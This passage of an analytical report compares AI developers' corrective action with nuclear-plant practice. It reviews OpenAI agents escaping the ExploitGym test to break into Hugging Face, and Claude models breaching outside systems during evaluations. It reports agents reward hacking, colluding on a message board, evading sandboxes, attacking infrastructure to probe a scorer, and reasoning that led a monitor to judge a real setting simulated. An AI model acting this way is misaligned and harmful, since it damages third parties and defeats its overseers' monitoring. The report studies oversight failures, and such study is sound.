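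The speed of change in AI is harder to deal with. Many US reactors have run for more than 40 years, so a search for trends over five years covers much the same equipment. An AI model may be out of date within a year, and a repair to its safeguards may not carry over to the next model. A developer therefore has more reason to keep a list of past faults and test every new model and platform against it. Lessons from one nuclear plant also often apply directly to another with the same design, whereas AI companies keep many details of their systems secret.

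AI also lacks settled standards for much of what a company would want to correct. An engineer at Davis-Besse could compare the reactor lid with a drawing that specified more than six inches of steel, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how often a model may deceive its developer. The comparison with nuclear plants works much better for routine controls, such as running classifiers on every platform.

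Other hazardous industries' methods of corrective action work least well for faults in a model's behaviour. A plant that replaces a corroded part can inspect the new one, but a developer that trains a model to stop cheating on tests has to rely largely on more tests, which the model may recognise as tests.

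## How AI developers have corrected known failures

US nuclear plant operators must establish the cause of any significant fault they find, prevent a recurrence and check that the repair worked. AI developers have promised less, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how they handled three sets of failures: four lapses that Anthropic found in 2024, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and the similar incidents that Anthropic then discovered in its own tests.

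### What developers promise

OpenAI's most detailed commitment concerns incidents. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which staff use to decide whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then determine "the root cause, scope, and impact", and OpenAI takes longer-term steps to address the cause. It also holds a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions.

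In its plan, OpenAI promises to look for the causes of an incident, but it treats the retrospective as optional and doesn't promise to test whether a fix worked. Skipping the retrospective is reasonable for a trivial incident, but since the plan already grades incidents by severity, OpenAI could require one above a certain grade.

Developers promise less corrective action for a breach that causes no incident. If OpenAI skipped a required test and nothing went wrong, its incident plan might not apply, and it promises a remediation plan for non-adherence only under the EU Code. Otherwise, it would have to take only the "proportional" corrective action that its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's RSP both promise. Proportionality is sensible, since a three-day delay doesn't warrant a month-long investigation, but a company can call almost any response proportional unless it has decided beforehand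 which faults need a full investigation.

For the other developers, the EU Code's rules on root causes and non-adherence are probably the strictest requirements for corrective action, though Meta declined to sign the Code. The public record of corrective action at these companies is also thin. Google and xAI eventually supplied the safety documents that critics had called overdue in 2025, but doing so did not address the cause of the delay.

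### Four lapses at Anthropic in 2024

Anthropic's October 2024 review found four shortfalls, all in how the company had tested its models. Anthropic changed the wording of its policy in response to three of them.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's remedy |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations three days late | Clearer wording, an interval of six months instead of three, and better tracking of compliance |
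| Staff replaced placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy | A new policy that no longer fixed particular tests in advance |
| Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required safety margin | Informal forecasts of how far results would improve before the next tests, in place of a fixed margin |
| Staff left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | Systematic tracking of such gaps |

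Changing a rule after breaking it is sometimes the right correction, even though it looks suspicious. The placeholder tests are the clearest example. Anthropic had always meant to replace them, and requiring staff to keep using a poor test until they had permission to use a better one would have made the company less safe. The rule's ambiguous wording was also partly at fault.

Anthropic's change from three months to six between rounds of tests is harder to judge. Its reason, that the shorter interval led to rushed work, is plausible. In Anthropic's own example of a normal year, computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain. At that rate, the longer interval raises the gain between rounds from about 1.7-fold to threefold. Anthropic limited the danger by also requiring new tests after a large enough jump in a model's training. Still, it accepted a longer gap in exchange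 for better tests, so it should be able to show that the later tests were better.

The case for dropping the safety margin is the weakest. A margin protects against whatever the tests have missed. Staff had failed to establish one, and Anthropic replaced the requirement with an informal forecast, without providing that protection another way. Anthropic could have defended the change by publishing its forecasts alongside the results of the next tests. If the forecasts were usually close to the results, a fixed margin would have been less necessary.

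Readers can test each of the three new rules by asking whether the company would have had good grounds for it if nobody had broken the old one. The answer is clearly yes for the placeholder tests, probably yes for the interval, and doubtful for the margin.

Fixing the missing techniques required a change in practice, which Anthropic made. It does not appear to have published a follow-up showing that the gaps stopped or that better tracking prevented late tests. Given how low Anthropic judged the risk to be, a short note a year later would have been enough.

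### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had received several warnings, which appear in its technical report of 26 August and in a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
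|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet | Did not escalate the finding as significant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
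| 8–13 July | Nothing, while agents regained internet access and then broke into Hugging Face | Continued the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about its own systems led it to evidence of its agents' role | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

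The repair of 5 July was a correction in the strict sense. Engineers blocked the flaw they had found, withdrew the exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. About a day after the tests resumed, agents found another way to the internet. The repair had not addressed the larger problem, which was that agents were searching for ways out and sharing what they found.

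OpenAI already had the information it needed to see the larger problem. A team had observed the agents' communication in May, as had the responders of 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that the agents' message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response in July. Similarly, staff at Davis-Besse cleaned the air coolers and changed the filters without connecting the symptoms.

The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of the warnings because a tool detected the activity and people investigated and found the source, but they let the run continue. They may have thought that aggressive behaviour was normal in a hacking test, which would have been an easy mistake to make. More alerts would not have helped much unless OpenAI also changed how staff were supposed to respond to them.

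Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of its agents' role about a week after the event. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already contained and announced the attack. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, and that details from both companies then linked the agents to the attack.

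### Why nobody was watching the test

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. The monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, which OpenAI considered its riskiest activities. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the break-in happened.

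The company had also switched off the safeguards it uses with customers so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. That goal justified switching off a classifier that blocks hacking, but not leaving out a monitor that only watches, since watching does not lower the score. A reviewer who listed each protection missing from the test and asked for the reason would probably have noticed that the company's reason did not apply to monitoring.

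OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clearly require such monitoring. Version 2 requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The framework rested on the assumption that a model below Critical becomes dangerous mainly when the company releases it. Double-loop learning would involve questioning that assumption, not just extending the monitors to one more kind of test.

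### The causes OpenAI and METR found

OpenAI identified four patterns in the models' behaviour:

- Agents sought high scores by unintended means, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They persisted with tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

It also named the missing monitoring, previously unknown flaws in its software, and weaknesses in how staff had escalated early warnings.

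The evidence about impossible tasks is particularly strong. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI also reviewed how it had trained the main model involved, a research prototype that it never meant to release. Past transcripts showed that the model had probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on, and that OpenAI's automatic scoring had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. This explanation is more useful than "the model misbehaved" because engineers can change the training. However, OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour went away, so the review doesn't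 establish how much each factor contributed.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had at first written that the models wanted the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared that it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for that.

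Since the agents already had the answers, it makes more sense to remove impossible tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping answers out of reach if the agents had mainly been looking for answers. OpenAI accepted much of this diagnosis in August and is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

METR's investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The researchers could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it disclosed. Readers commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that the team was far too small, that OpenAI had too much control over the text, and that the investigators had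 relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the transcripts even though that model had taken part in the attack.

These criticisms are fair, but they do little to weaken the main findings about the agents, which rest on a very large number of messages. The more important limit is that METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned remedies. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

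### What OpenAI changed

On 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that every workload involving the research prototype's family of models was shut down. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, but on 29 July staff found another version still receiving a little traffic. An extent-of-condition review needs a second check because the first list of affected systems is often incomplete.

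Fortune (2026) reports that the two-week pause in other training was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because they were also needed in case its Astra model was rated Critical. Although the pause was not itself corrective action, it gave engineers time to make repairs before the same conditions returned.

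The new monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which study the model's reasoning and actions. For Astra, OpenAI requires the system for all tool use, not only for training and evaluations. Using the simpler detectors first reduces the overhead, but it is still substantial at about 20%, and a future manager under pressure might be tempted to cut back the monitoring. An auditor should therefore check coverage regularly by comparing the list of jobs that ran with the list of those the system monitored.

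Staff must now pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, and this rule is probably more important than the detectors. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real and still let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to stop the run if the system had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

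OpenAI is also strengthening its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The company announced the framework that describes the plan on 28 May, within days of the first team seeing the agents' unauthorised activity. The plan listed employee escalation as one way to detect an incident. It was already in writing during all three early warnings, so the main question about the new version is whether staff will use it.

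On 26 August, OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident during training and testing. It had also planned to present its findings to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, but did not mention the outcome in that day's post. The public therefore knows much more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why staff let the June run continue.

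### Whether OpenAI's fixes have held

OpenAI tested its new monitoring system against records of the incident and found that it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop them if staff had followed the 30-minute rule.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. For its review of past transcripts, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the system in daily use benefited from that work, the test shows little about how well it would detect behaviour it had not been prepared for. The test also measured only whether the system raised an alert, not how people responded, which is where the process had failed in June.

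OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This supports its view that the missing safeguards mattered. But OpenAI will sometimes need to test models without those safeguards, and this result doesn't show that such tests would be safe.

Some of the remedies were also unfinished. Under "Changes made", the technical report lists tools that OpenAI "is developing" to test its security automatically and to halt evaluations across the company. An auditor would leave those items open until the tools were working. Astra never cheated when OpenAI later ran a new test that gave it tempting opportunities to do so, but METR's three-week exercise at the company, reported in October, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

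An unannounced drill would test the whole process better. OpenAI could run a harmless program that imitates an escaping agent at three in the morning and record how long the people on call take to pause the run. OpenAI already plans to use automated probes to test regularly whether its controls are operating. Publishing the number of drills and the share that staff handled in time would reveal little that an attacker could use.

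### New rules for investigating and disclosing incidents

The Decoder reports that after the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced those motives. METR would ideally have independent researchers lead these investigations, or at least review them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The article adds that researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, which reported in July that the agents entered four accounts on other services during the incident, and separately that they used various public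 websites without breaking into them. The ten sites could be among those public websites. A law would need to define which kinds of use a company must report, or each company will count differently. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents may depend partly on such definitions.

### Anthropic's first search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to conduct an extent-of-condition review, checking its own tests for the same fault. Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, as soon as it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI's on-call staff had made the opposite choice in June. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It notified its testing partner, Irregular, and began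 contacting the organisations on 27 July, then told the public on 30 July.

In that first account, Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open, apparently because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the activity.

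Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR. In September, Anthropic disclosed that the missing transcripts included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Its July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was therefore wrong. Both this error and the failure to notice the missing classifiers on the contractors' platforms came from carefully checking an incomplete list.

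### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic responded by widening the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These transcripts included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, records from training, and logs from agents that other agents had started. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

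Checking that the search found the four known incidents was a sensible test, but a small one. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what those incidents looked like. It could have learned more by hiding a few dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

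Even so, this was a much better response than only adding the missing transcripts. Anthropic treated the omission as a fault in its method and searched far beyond the tests where it expected problems. The Next Web points out that few other developers have the resources for a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A developer that searched less thoroughly would therefore have had less to report.

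All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by Irregular. The Next Web had earlier reported on three breaches at three AI labs that involved one vendor, and it describes the problem as one in the evaluation supply chain. An extent-of-condition review by a single developer would miss the vendor's tests for other clients. The vendor could do such a review itself, or developers could agree to tell each other when they find a fault in a shared supplier's work.

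### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that Claude had mostly acted on a false belief that everything it reached was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

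Anthropic tested the explanation by rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

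Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. In July, the company had suggested that a clearer prompt might have prevented the problem. The later conclusion changes the remedy, because a clearer prompt would probably help with a model like Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 might have explained the new instructions away too.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it tested one possible contributor by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this model tried to break out of simulated test environments and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment shows that faulty training tasks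 can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in the four incidents. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning did not increase during the training runs it examined.

Admitting that the cause is unknown is better than naming a convenient one. Because the cause is unknown, part of this problem should stay open by nuclear plant standards.

### What Anthropic fixed, and what it tested

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run, blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also wrote rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. These partners should confirm before each evaluation that the environment has no internet access, check that each task is solvable, state what is off limits, and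 monitor the test in real time. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place.

Anthropic then checked its protections against the incidents, with mixed results. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and the protections in its coding product would have blocked two of them. But a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

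That last result is valuable because a company interested only in reassurance would have left it out. It also matters for the search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude did the second stage of reading. The search found the Mythos 5 incident, but a similar model could have persuaded Claude to dismiss an incident in another transcript.

In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If the figures carry over to real settings, the fix is partial, and Anthropic still depends on isolating and monitoring the model.

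In an earlier repair, in April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' valid warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, much as people at OpenAI overruled a valid automated warning in June. Anthropic is making such dismissals harder.

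METR agreed to investigate these incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This is considerably better than six days at OpenAI, but METR can test the remedies only if the investigation covers them.

### How the three responses compare

| | Anthropic's 2024 lapses | OpenAI after Hugging Face | Anthropic's 2026 test incidents |
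|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Partly the policy's own wording and timetable | Several causes in training, monitoring and escalation; human decisions still under review in August | Open internet connection; no single root cause for the models' reasoning |
| Extent | A review of compliance that reported only faults in evaluations | Reviews of millions of past transcripts | 141,006 runs, then 481 million transcripts |
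| Verification | No public follow-up | Monitoring tested on records of the incident | Several protections tested on the incidents, including one that failed |
| Framework | New edition at once | Revision announced, but probably not in force by mid-November | No known change to the RSP |

Anthropic's 2026 response was the most thorough in determining the extent of the problem and in verification, although it began only after another company's accident. OpenAI had the harder problem, because its agents got past working barriers and acted together, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI also had warnings it could have acted on, and its first fix lasted about a day.

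Oddly, as the last row shows, Anthropic changed its framework immediately for four lapses that it considered almost harmless, but after the much more serious events of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their new rules mainly in blog posts. A practical reason is that a company can publish a post in days, while a good revision of a framework takes months. OpenAI would also have been unwise to rewrite its rules before it understood what had happened.

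Under California's SB 53, a company has to publish its reasons for dropping a promise from its safety framework, but not for dropping one made only in a blog post. In the second case, it could still be liable if it misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI requires monitoring of every tool-using evaluation of its most capable models, and Anthropic requires partners to check for internet access before each test. Both requirements would be specific enough to enforce if the companies moved them into their frameworks.
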